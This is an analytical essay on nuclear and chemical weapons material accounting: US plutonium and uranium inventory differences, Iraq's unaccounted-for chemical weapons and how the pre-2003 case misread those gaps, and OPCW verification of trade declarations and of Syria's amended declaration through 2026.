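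South Africa also had much less to lose by cooperating, because it had dismantled its weapons before the inspectors arrived. A book chapter, *I At Least Want to Be Guilty*, treats its dealings with the IAEA as part of a longer process of coercive bargaining, in which giving in to the agency often meant giving in to the United States. North Korea received the demand for access during a large American and South Korean military exercise, which it cited when it turned the inspectors away. A refusal is some evidence of guilt, but a government may also refuse for military or political reasons.

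### What the United States could not account for

The American government has published balances for its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, covering both weapons and civil work. It could enter its own plants and read its own secret files, and it had nobody to hide the material from. Its figures give an idea of how much material an honest state might be unable to account for.

| | Plutonium, 1944–1994 | Plutonium, 1944–2009 | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 1945–1996 |
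|---|---|---|---|
| Total acquired | 111.4 tonnes | 111.7 tonnes | 864.4 tonnes |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Difference as a share of the total | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Difference in significant quantities | 350 | 300 | 128 |
| Remaining stock | 99.5 tonnes | 95.4 tonnes | 620.3 tonnes |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, part of a history published in 1996, attributes the plutonium difference to hold-up, spills, recording errors and measurement problems, especially with waste. About 68 per cent of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which the department takes as a sign that measurement errors were the cause. That is reasonable, though larger errors would also make a theft easier to hide.

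Later clean-up work supported the official explanation. By 2009 workers had recovered about 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) also raises the estimate of plutonium in waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho for burial between 1954 and 1970, from the 332 kg originally recorded to 1,101 kg. The 769 kg increase would account for most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats, although the department had not yet deducted it from the inventory difference.

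The revised figure comes from old records and calculations, so it is weaker evidence than a new measurement of the drums. However, the analysts lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968, so they did not simply raise every entry to close the gap.

*Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the plutonium discarded by 2009 at about 12.7 tonnes, compared with the department's 9.7 tonnes. If the two figures cover the same material, the 3-tonne gap is larger than the whole inventory difference, and either one of the estimates is wrong or American reactors made more plutonium than the records show. The department says it is unsure how much they made.

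The U.S. Department of Energy's calculated stock of highly enriched uranium matches its actual stock exactly, at 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235, because the calculation subtracts the 3.2-tonne inventory difference as though it were a known loss. When the department did the same calculation for total uranium, the actual stock was 9.6 tonnes larger than the calculated one. The department attributes this mainly to missing records of uranium blending before 1976 at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee.

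The total also conceals larger differences at individual sites. Y-12 had a shortfall of 1,017 kg of uranium-235, while the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had an apparent surplus of 422 kg. For one enrichment plant, the U.S. Department of Energy had previously published a surplus of 43 kg, but it had mistakenly copied the figure for 1987 alone. The department gave the cumulative figure as a shortfall of 113 kg, a difference of more than six significant quantities.

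The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists a cumulative inventory difference of 345 kg of uranium-235 for NUMEC, the Pennsylvania company suspected of supplying uranium to Israel, and one of 325 kg for Nuclear Fuel Services, another commercial processor. NUMEC's loss was therefore not unique, but one cannot say whether its rate of loss was unusual without knowing how much uranium each company handled.

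The 3.2-tonne figure excludes uranium lost inside the machinery of the large American enrichment plants, because the department could not tell how much of it was highly enriched. Inspectors in South Africa had the most difficulty with this same part of the process. The 0.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a state should be able to explain about an enrichment plant.

The American results suggest that an honest state might fail to explain about 2 per cent of the plutonium it had ever made, and a state with poor records might do worse. At 2.5 per cent, the unexplained amount reaches one significant quantity once a state has made 320 kg. North Korea's reactor had made far less. Albright estimated that the fuel unloaded in 1994 contained 25 kg of plutonium, and 2.5 per cent of that is about 0.6 kg. Ordinary losses could not plausibly account for a missing bomb's worth in a programme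 that small, but they could conceal hundreds of bombs' worth in a programme the size of the American one.

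## Iraq's unaccounted-for chemical weapons, 1991 to 2004

The United States could leave 2.4 tonnes of plutonium unexplained because no outside body had a right to an explanation. Iraq no longer had that freedom after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles for destruction under international supervision, and kept economic sanctions in force until it did. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do this work and left Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002, less than four months before an American-led coalition invaded. The coalition's governments had cited gaps in Iraq's chemical accounts as part of their case for war.

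### The balance

UNSCOM's account for each chemical worked like a nuclear material balance, and the amounts subtracted included those used in war and those destroyed by bombing. Anything left over should still have been in Iraq. The table uses figures from UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) for mustard, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs, and for sarin-type nerve agents.

| Tonnes | Mustard | Sarin-type agents |
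|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,850 | 795 |
| Used in the war with Iran | −2,070 | −650 |
| Discarded during production | −100 | – |
| Destroyed by bombing in 1991 | – | −35 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | −596 | −127 |
| Remainder | 84 | −17 |

The mustard remainder is close to the 80 tonnes or so that inspectors thought might be missing, in up to 550 artillery shells and 450 aerial bombs. The sarin remainder is negative, which would imply that Iraq got rid of more than it made. UNMOVIC attributes this to the production figure counting crude agent, while the amount in munitions was estimated from average fills. Inspectors were still looking for about 40 tonnes of sarin, in some 4,800 untraced rocket warheads and 12 untraced bombs.

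The largest entry, the amount used against Iran, was also the weakest because it relied on Iraq's own account. A 5 per cent error in the mustard figure would come to about 100 tonnes, more than the whole gap. Sources also disagree on the declared figure. UNMOVIC gives it as 2,070 tonnes, while the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, gives it as about 1,800.

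### Destruction without records

In April 1991 Iraq's leaders declared some of their chemical weapons and hid the rest, expecting inspections to be brief and ineffective. In late June, guards fired warning shots over the heads of an IAEA team, which still photographed hidden uranium enrichment equipment. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the uproar made Iraq's leaders fear another war. Officials ordered Mahmud Bilal, a scientist from the chemical weapons programme, to destroy every hidden chemical and biological munition within 48 hours. When he said this was impossible, they had the air force and the missile force help him. His teams did most of the work in July 1991, with no inspectors present and almost no paperwork.

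Iraq told UNSCOM about part of this destruction in March 1992, when inspectors could examine only pits and scrap. At one firing range, where Iraq said it had blown up 157 bombs filled with biological agents, UNSCOM dug up three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 more in 1997, then stopped because of unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed the digging in February 2003 and recovered eight whole bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that this would settle the matter, because the biological bombs had the same base plates as a chemical model and nobody knew for certain how many of either Iraq had made. Iraq declared a combined total of 1,200 in 1992 and 1,550 after 1995.

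Iraq had changed other declarations too. Until July 1995 it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. The next month Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it said Kamal had hidden on his chicken farm, and issued new declarations. UNSCOM also tried to check Iraq's munitions figures against suppliers' records, but the main suppliers did not provide theirs.

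Under the Security Council's resolutions, Iraq had to prove that the weapons were gone. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute, now ran UNMOVIC. In *An Update on Inspection*, his report to the Council, Blix (2003) said that Iraqi officials wanted the benefit of the doubt, but that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. He thought Iraq should be able to find budgets, letters of credit and other papers in its archives.

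The rule makes sense because a government knows far more about its own weapons than inspectors can discover by searching a country. But it works only if the government still has the proof. Iraq said it had destroyed its papers on VX, a nerve agent, and as evidence produced handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy them. One would expect such notes whether Iraq was ending a programme or hiding one. Testimony was the other possible evidence, but Iraq did not give UNMOVIC a list of 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction until 12 February 2003, five weeks before the invasion.

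### 6,526 bombs from the war with Iran

In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters that listed the bombs dropped in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq handed it over only after UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM. It showed that the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared about 19,500. If the document was complete, 6,526 bombs had never been used, and they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard.

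Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 and that it was incomplete because it left out three airbases that had been occupied in 1991 and had lost their records. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003 and had asked for the officer's name and whereabouts. Inspectors could confirm that Iraq had destroyed more than 2,000 filled bombs and some 10,000 empty ones under supervision, but they could not tell from this how many it had dropped on Iran.

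Unlike the gaps at Tokai and Thorp, this one came from a discrepancy between two Iraqi records of how many bombs had been used, not from a physical count. There was a shortfall only if the record with the lower figure was right.

The survey group took the document as a further sign of Iraqi deception, but its account of the war still uses Iraq's declared figure of almost 19,500 bombs. The group also reports that Iraq used agent during the war as fast as it could make it, which counts against a surplus of 1,000 tonnes. Such a surplus would have been larger than the entire stock Iraq was known to still have in 1991. The search after the invasion found no cache of chemical bombs. Iraq's explanation is therefore probably close to the truth, although no one has produced the missing airbase records.

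### 550 mustard shells

Iraq said it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mainly mustard, fired more than 54,000 of them and had 13,500 left before the Gulf War. UNSCOM could not trace about 550 of the mustard shells. They would have held only a couple of tonnes of agent, but UNMOVIC took them seriously because Iraqi mustard degrades slowly. Inspectors opened shells stored for at least 12 years and found the agent still highly pure.

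Iraq gave several explanations for the 550 missing shells. According to the survey group, most Iraqi officials said that the shells had burned by accident near Karbala after the Gulf War. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission told UNMOVIC that the figures behind the discrepancy were approximations. That could easily be true, since 550 is about 1 per cent of the shells that Iraq said it had fired and 4 per cent of those it said it had left. UNMOVIC had not finished checking when the Iraq War began.

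The survey group questioned senior officials after the invasion and got conflicting accounts. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the former minister in charge of military industry, said that the Special Republican Guard had kept all 550 shells at Suwayrah and that Iraq had decided to declare them just before the war. Another official remembered a discussion of burned shells, and a third remembered no discussion of Suwayrah. The group could not confirm Huwaysh's account and left the question open, even though it had an occupying army behind it and the officials in custody, which put it in a much better position than the inspectors had been in.

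The Iraq Survey Group had recovered 53 old chemical munitions by the time it reported, all apparently made before 1991. Eleven were shells of the same calibre as the 550 missing ones, but there was no evidence to show whether they were among them. Insurgents had used one of the eleven, and a different shell containing the ingredients of sarin, as roadside bombs, possibly without knowing what they held. The other 41 munitions were rockets from a depot at Khamisiyah, where UNSCOM could not account for 350 to 400 rockets. American troops had blown up bunkers there in 1991 without knowing that some held chemical weapons, and looters had later dumped the contents nearby.

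According to later declassified American findings, reproduced by National Review, about 500 chemical munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin had been recovered since 2003. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported, was not surprised that Iraq had lost track of such weapons. He said in The Intercept's *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015) that Iraq had used 101,000 chemical munitions against Iran, and he doubted that the United States could have kept track of all its own munitions in a war. Iraq's chemical shells often looked the same as its ordinary ones, and sometimes only an X-ray could tell them apart.

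### The ingredients of VX

Iraq's statements about VX were its least trustworthy. Before 1995 it admitted to making only a few grams. It then admitted to 0.26 tonnes, and finally to 3.9 tonnes, which it said had spoiled and which it said it had poured away in 1988 and 1991. UNSCOM's soil samples contained the remains of VX but could not show how much Iraq had dumped. In February 1998 a panel of experts estimated that Iraq had the capacity to make as much as 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, of uncertain quality.

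Making VX also requires precursor chemicals. Iraq said that bombing had destroyed some of these, that others had spoiled in storage, and that it had destroyed the rest itself. UNMOVIC found significant discrepancies for all the main ones. It could not determine how much remained of 1,772 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, which is also used to make sarin and mustard. UNSCOM had also supervised the destruction of more thionyl chloride than Iraq had declared it had, which showed that Iraq's records were unreliable even where they did not conceal anything.

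In early 2003 Iraq proposed measuring the discarded VX and one precursor in the soil. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that they could measure them accurately after so long. They also pointed out that the result would not help much, because the main question was whether Iraq had learned to make VX that could be stored.

Bilal told the survey group that his teams had mixed 157 tons of another precursor, phosphorus pentasulphide, with soil near Fallujah, and UNSCOM's excavations had accounted for about that amount. He said they had also destroyed 55 tons of choline, the precursor in the soil proposal. They had forgotten 10 tons of a mustard gas ingredient in Samarra and remembered it a month after the other chemicals were gone. Iraq had never declared it.

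Iraq had always denied putting VX into weapons, apart from an artillery rocket and three bombs that it said it had filled to test storage. The survey group found that Iraq had lied and had dropped the three bombs on Iran in 1988. Inspectors were right to doubt the denial, but Iraq was hiding a past attack, and the weapons no longer existed.

### How "unaccounted for" came to mean "hidden"

Blix's language was careful but easy to misread. In December 2002 he said that, without more evidence from Iraq, "one cannot have confidence that there do not remain weapons of mass destruction", according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. In January he told the Council that the 1,000 tonnes of agent in the bombs were unaccounted for. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) repeated the figure but warned that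 "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". He did not exclude the possibility either, and said that Iraq should present the weapons or credible evidence that they were gone.

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had addressed the Council nine days earlier. He listed the 550 shells, the 6,500 bombs and the 1,000 tonnes, and correctly called them unaccounted for. He then said that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had a current stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. Listeners were likely to take the unaccounted-for items as evidence for that estimate.

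Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave the House of Commons a similar list on 18 March, before it voted on the war. He said it was "palpably absurd" to believe that Saddam had decided in the last few years to destroy the weapons. Iraq said it had used most of them against Iran and destroyed the rest in 1991, when it had an obvious motive for doing so.

The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* made the same kind of inference about missiles, saying that gaps in Iraq's accounting "suggest that Saddam retains a covert force" of up to a few dozen missiles. Although the word "suggest" is cautious, the report inferred the existence of weapons directly from missing paperwork.

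### What the gaps were worth

The survey group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions afterwards. The group acknowledged weaknesses in this judgement. It had relied heavily on Bilal, whose story it could not verify physically. Its experts had reviewed only about a tenth of Iraq's enormous stock of ordinary munitions, and looters had stripped many sites. But its interviews with nearly 30 key scientists and its visits to the most suspicious depots all supported the judgement, and a large hidden stockpile would probably have come to light since.

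The main error was to treat the absence of proof of destruction as proof of possession. Iraq's accounts would have had the same gaps whether it had kept the weapons or burned them in secret without keeping records. The discrepancies should therefore have left an analyst who thought Iraq was probably hiding weapons about as suspicious as before. As with alarms at a plutonium plant, the conclusion depended mainly on how likely cheating had seemed beforehand.

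Iraq's history gave analysts reason to think cheating was very likely, but they counted that history twice. They suspected Iraq because it had lied, then treated each gap in its accounts as fresh confirmation, although the gaps came largely from the secret destruction that had followed the first lie. Iraq's deceptions also had more than one purpose. Besides the VX attack, Iraq had concealed its use of some chemical bombs against the Shia uprising of March 1991, and inspectors had wrongly recorded those bombs as accounted for.

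Suspicion also affected how analysts read other evidence. They had taken certain tanker trucks at munitions depots for decontamination vehicles, and Powell presented the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons. Blix told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine. The survey group investigated 11 suspect depots and found plausible innocent explanations for the activity there. Musayyib, the depot thought to have the strongest link to chemical weapons, had held none.

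By mid-February 2003, UNMOVIC had made more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites, almost always with prompt access. It had found no chemical weapons apart from a few empty munitions, and its samples were consistent with Iraq's declarations. These results could not prove that Iraq had no chemical weapons, but they were more likely if it had none than if it had hundreds of tonnes of agent, so they should have lowered the estimate.

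The Council had also never said how large an unexplained remainder it would accept. UNMOVIC tried to protect Iraq from what it called "moving of the goalposts" by listing what Iraq could do about each issue, but the lists asked for credible evidence that *all* of an imported chemical had been consumed, destroyed or spoiled. With its record-keeping, Iraq could not have met that standard for chemicals it had shipped, spilled and dropped in bombs during an eight-year war.

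A tolerance would have been hard to set. A couple of tonnes of mustard is a small fraction of 2,850 tonnes, but it could still kill many people. The tolerance would also have had to reflect how long each agent lasts. Much of Iraq's sarin fell below Iraq's own minimum purity within 3 to 12 months, and UNMOVIC thought the missing sarin warheads were unlikely to be usable. Mustard lasts longer, so the mustard shells deserved more attention than their tonnage alone would justify.

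Inspectors sometimes accepted incomplete proof. UNSCOM accepted Iraq's claim that it had converted about 15,500 empty chemical shells into conventional ones after finding about 1,800 of them. UNMOVIC also suggested that stronger long-term monitoring might make up for issues that could not be resolved. Monitoring would not have found every old shell, but it would have made new production hard to hide. The IAEA had already reached that position with Iraq's nuclear programme, on which it had no unresolved disarmament issues by December 1998.

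### The case for the inference

Defenders of the pre-war judgement can reply that Iraq's own conduct was to blame for it. Iraq had hidden weapons, shot over inspectors' heads and denied having a biological programme for four years. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to some 12,000 pages but contained little new evidence, and it omitted a table showing the import of 650 kg of material for growing bacteria. Blix thought that the omission looked deliberate, because someone had renumbered the pages. The Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council* records the protest of Iraq's UN ambassador that "We open all doors", but Blix was asking for documents and witnesses as well as access.

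The survey group's findings also support part of this case. The group concluded that Saddam intended to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Foreign governments could reasonably have feared that Iraq would use chemical weapons again, as it had against Iran and its own people.

These arguments justified suspicion, continued sanctions, more inspections and the charge that Iraq had failed to do what the Security Council required, but they did not justify telling the public that a stockpile existed or how large it was. Even if every charge of Iraqi dishonesty was true, the accounts could not show whether Iraq still had 1,000 tonnes of agent or had used them against Iran in the 1980s.

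Iraq's secret destruction of the weapons removed a danger, but the missing records prolonged the sanctions it had hoped to escape. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons secretly had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

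## Chemical weapons declarations: trade mismatches and Syria

Iraq had to account for its chemicals under orders from the Security Council, but most countries do so through a yearly declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin and mustard, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement but can also be used to make a blister agent. Within 90 days of the end of each year, every member tells the OPCW how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported and exported, country by country. The importing and exporting governments therefore report the same trade, and their figures often disagree.

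### When import and export figures disagree

The OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, treat a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the quantity at which a plant would have to declare the chemical. That threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, 1 tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals, and 100 kg or 1 kg for the few Schedule 2 chemicals that are poisonous enough to be weapons themselves. If one country reports selling 400 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and its partner reports buying 375, the Secretariat sends no query, but if the partner reports 360, it queries both governments.

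The threshold is a fixed weight, like the 8 kg for plutonium, so it flags large traders more often than small ones. A bookkeeping error of 1 per cent will trigger a query in a trade of 5,000 tonnes but not in one of 500. A gap below the threshold is not necessarily harmless. A difference of 29 tonnes in phosphorus trichloride, one of the sarin ingredients that Iraq could not account for, would not trigger a query.

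Shipments that cross the end of the year are a common innocent cause of mismatches. If a country exports 40 tonnes a month and each cargo takes a month to arrive, the exporter reports 480 tonnes in the first year and the importer 440. In the second year both report 480, because the importer receives the previous December's cargo while the latest one is still at sea. If the exporter then ships 100 tonnes instead of 40 in the last month of the third year, the gap that year is 60 tonnes. The running total of the gaps always equals the amount at sea on 31 December, so it rises and falls with the size of the last cargo. If somebody were siphoning off part of every shipment, the total would keep growing. Adding up several years of figures is therefore an easy way to tell shipments in transit from missing chemicals.

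Mixtures can also cause mismatches. A common commercial grade of triethanolamine is 85 per cent pure. If the exporter declares the gross weight of a 300-tonne shipment and the importer declares only the pure chemical, their figures will differ by 45 tonnes. Members need not declare mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, so a country that sets a lower threshold may report cargoes that its trading partner correctly leaves out.

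Customs codes do not always match the convention's lists either. Until 2017 the international tariff put triethanolamine under the same code as its salts, which the convention does not control, so a government that took its figures from customs data would have counted both. Some governments, including the United States, ask a company to report its trade in a Schedule 3 chemical only when that trade exceeds 30 tonnes a year. If one firm exports 10 tonnes to each of six buyers in another country, the exporting country may declare 60 tonnes and the importing country none.

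To settle a discrepancy, the Secretariat writes to both governments, which check with their companies and customs offices. Nobody weighs the cargo again, because by then the buyer has usually made it into a product such as shampoo. A government that finds a mistake amends its declaration. The Secretariat cannot correct the figure, because the convention makes each state responsible for its own declaration. A query can stay open simply because a small national office has no staff to answer it.

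This comparison resembles the check on shippers and receivers of nuclear material, but it is cruder because it uses yearly totals instead of individual deliveries. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a trade that both governments leave out produces no mismatch.

### Counting weapons into a destruction plant

Inspectors can account for weapons better during destruction because they are present while it happens. The convention's Verification Annex requires them to confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons, and then that the plant has destroyed them. They check the stored weapons against the declaration, seal those that leave, and check the seals and the count again when they arrive at the plant. They then monitor the process in person and through instruments until the agent cannot easily be turned back into a weapon and the casings are scrap.

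The number of munitions should match the declaration exactly, but the weight of agent will not. Suppose a state declares 1,000 shells with 5 kg of mustard in each. The plant drains 4,600 kg, and about 300 kg of thickened residue stays in the shells and burns with the metal. The last 100 kg may have leaked or broken down in storage, or the factory may have slightly underfilled the shells decades earlier. Inspectors can accept this discrepancy because they have seen 1,000 full shells go in and 1,000 empty casings come out. Bulk containers allow no such check, so inspectors have to weigh each one before and after draining and test its contents.

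The OPCW reports that its members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of agent in their declared stockpiles. Thousands of weighings of old, half-solid liquids could not have matched the original declarations to the tonne. The exact agreement must come partly from how the accounts were kept, either because states amended their declarations during destruction or because the totals count each weapon as holding its declared amount of agent. This does not matter much when inspectors have watched every item go in to be destroyed.

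None of this touches weapons that a state never declared, and Syria's account of its own destruction balanced too.

### Syria's declaration and its twenty amendments

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW Secretariat reports in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed, as have all 27 facilities.

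In 2014 the Secretariat set up the Declaration Assessment Team to check whether the original declaration was correct and complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, asked for documents and took samples. Over the next ten years Syria amended its declaration 20 times, as Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, recounts in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*

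Amendments alone are weak evidence of bad faith. An honest government that searched its archives properly would keep finding omissions, and an inspectorate that punished corrections would receive fewer of them. The content of Syria's amendments is stronger evidence. In 2014 Syria disclosed a laboratory that had made ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. A government is less likely to forget a ricin laboratory it ran until recently than to lose a delivery note.

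The team recorded each unanswered question as an outstanding issue. By late 2024 it had opened 26 and closed seven. The OPCW has not published the closed files, so outsiders cannot say exactly what settled each issue. Its requests to Syria indicate that it wanted original production records, access to places and people, and a declaration that agreed with the laboratory results. A new verbal account alone did not close an issue.

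Two of the open issues show the difference. Syria had declared one plant as a production facility that had never made weapons. Samples and other material collected since 2014 indicated that workers there had produced nerve agent or loaded it into weapons, and the Secretariat asked Syria to declare what it had made and how much. In September 2020, inspectors sampled large containers at another declared plant and found a pure warfare agent. Pure agent in storage containers implied undeclared production, whereas traces might have come from old contamination. To resolve either issue, Syria would have had to change its declaration, because a better explanation would not have been enough.

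Syria also said that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs and shells into conventional weapons and then used or destroyed them. UNSCOM had accepted a similar claim from Iraq after finding about an eighth of the converted shells. Syria provided too little evidence for a comparable check, so its claim remained unresolved. Even if the claim was true of most of the munitions, Syria could have hidden a few dozen, enough for several attacks.

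### Sarin after the stockpile had gone

In the spring of 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its ingredients for making it. An OPCW investigation team reported in April 2020 reasonable grounds to believe the air force had used sarin at Ltamenah on two days in March 2017 and chlorine on another.

Only the sarin attacks bear directly on the declaration. Chlorine is an industrial chemical used to treat drinking water, and a state can buy it without keeping a secret stockpile. Sarin has no such use and does not keep well. Syria had either held back some of sarin's ingredients or made more, and its declaration was wrong in both cases.

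This is a much stronger inference than the one governments drew from Iraq's missing paperwork. In Syria, investigators had found traces of the weapons in craters and blood samples, so the missing paperwork only raised the question of how many more there were.

The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days from July 2020 to declare the places involved in the Ltamenah attacks, declare any weapons it still had, and resolve all the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the full conference of member states suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* stresses how limited the suspension was. Syria could still attend meetings, and it remained bound by all its duties to make declarations and admit inspectors.

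Cooperation got worse. Syria refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert, and its regular consultations with the team stalled for much of the next two years. In July 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, evidence from a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen them about 60 km from the site of the strike, and had told Syria not to move them without written permission.

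### After the change of government

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and his successors invited the OPCW back. The new government inherited his government's declaration, because a change of rulers does not end a state's obligations, but had no reason to defend it.

Teams began visiting sites in March 2025, and the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in Damascus that October. The Secretariat has information that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared, may have been involved in the weapons programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited just over 20 and thought that at least four might have to be declared. If that proportion held, about 20 of the suspected sites would have to be declared. The real number is probably lower, because inspectors are likely to have visited the most promising sites first. At the pace of those first 14 months,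 the remaining visits would take more than four years.

Samples from decaying buried barrels contained one warfare agent in August 2025 and a second in January 2026. Laboratory results can show what is in a barrel but not who buried it or whether anyone was hiding it. Interviews help with those questions. The OPCW Secretariat's March report, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), notes that former weapons experts had given information supporting its view that the old government had not declared everything.

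Inspections can be difficult even when a government is willing. The teams had to leave on 17 March 2026 because of threats linked to the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran. After Assad fell, Israeli aircraft had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from hostile groups. The bombing may have destroyed some weapons, but it also damaged the evidence of what the sites had held.

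### The find of May 2026

Inspectors returned and, in May, searched several undeclared places in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, some chemicals and equipment stored separately, and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany puts the total at more than 70 munitions. The Syrian state news agency article *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the bombs were the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta.

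Abdulghany calls this proof that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's first report was more restrained because laboratories were still analysing the chemicals. Abdulghany points to hexamine, a stabiliser that Syria used in making sarin, but hexamine is also an ordinary industrial chemical and would prove little alone. The bombs are better evidence, because a government whose air force was dropping that model in 2017 could not have believed in good faith that it had none left.

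The find shows that the declaration was incomplete, but because the munitions were empty, it does not show how much agent Syria had kept back.

Syria's next steps are the best public example of a gap closing properly. On 15 June it amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions and two storage sites. Inspectors visited the stores in August, found that the contents matched the new declaration, and watched workers destroy 42 bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The process took about three months from discovery to destruction, and inspectors had something to count at each step.

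The amendment left the number of outstanding issues unchanged, with 19 of the 26 still open on 29 June 2026, two weeks later and 18 months after Assad fell. The OPCW had received more than 50,000 pages of documents by April and had to register each one before its analysts could use it. Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents by October, according to the state news agency report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). To decide whether a batch of precursor went into a weapon in 2012, analysts have to find the right page among these documents, and perhaps a witness who can explain it.

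The search has continued. In early November a team identified what it thought was equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members later that month (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Two days after her speech, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first missile under OPCW supervision.

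### Giving the vote back before the account closed

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing everything the Council had demanded, which it still has not done. In November 2025 the conference handed the decision to the Council through OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), and the Council could now take progress into account. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from 67 countries.

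This meant judging Syria by its conduct instead of the accuracy of its declaration. The change was reasonable because the old standard may be impossible to meet. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that his country will ever have a completely accurate declaration, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). A government that could never regain its vote would have less reason to keep searching. The Council also kept some leverage, since on the same day it approved plans for inspecting the two stores and verifying the destruction.

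The conference said its decision responded to Syria's particular circumstances and set no precedent, but other governments will probably cite it anyway. If they do, the OPCW should be able to explain that Syria was different because a new government opened the sites and corrected the declaration. A long-standing ruler who offered some cooperation after years of refusal would not fit that description.

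### What separated Syria from an honest state with poor records

Syria allows an unusual comparison because two successive governments have had the same incomplete records. The table lists the signs inspectors had of Assad's concealment and what each would mean in an honest state.

| Sign | Under Assad | In an honest state with poor records | Visible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated amendments | 20 in a decade | Likely, as archives come to light | 2014 |
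| Missing documents | Few original production records | Likely after a war | 2014 |
| Samples that contradict the declaration | Nerve agent where Syria had declared no production | Unlikely, unless old waste explains it | 2015 |
| Changing explanations | New accounts that altered earlier ones | Possible, but they should converge | 2016 |
| Use of a banned agent | Sarin at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun | Not possible without an undeclared source | 2017 |
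| Refused access | A visa denied to the lead expert | Rare, and brief if security is the reason | 2021 |
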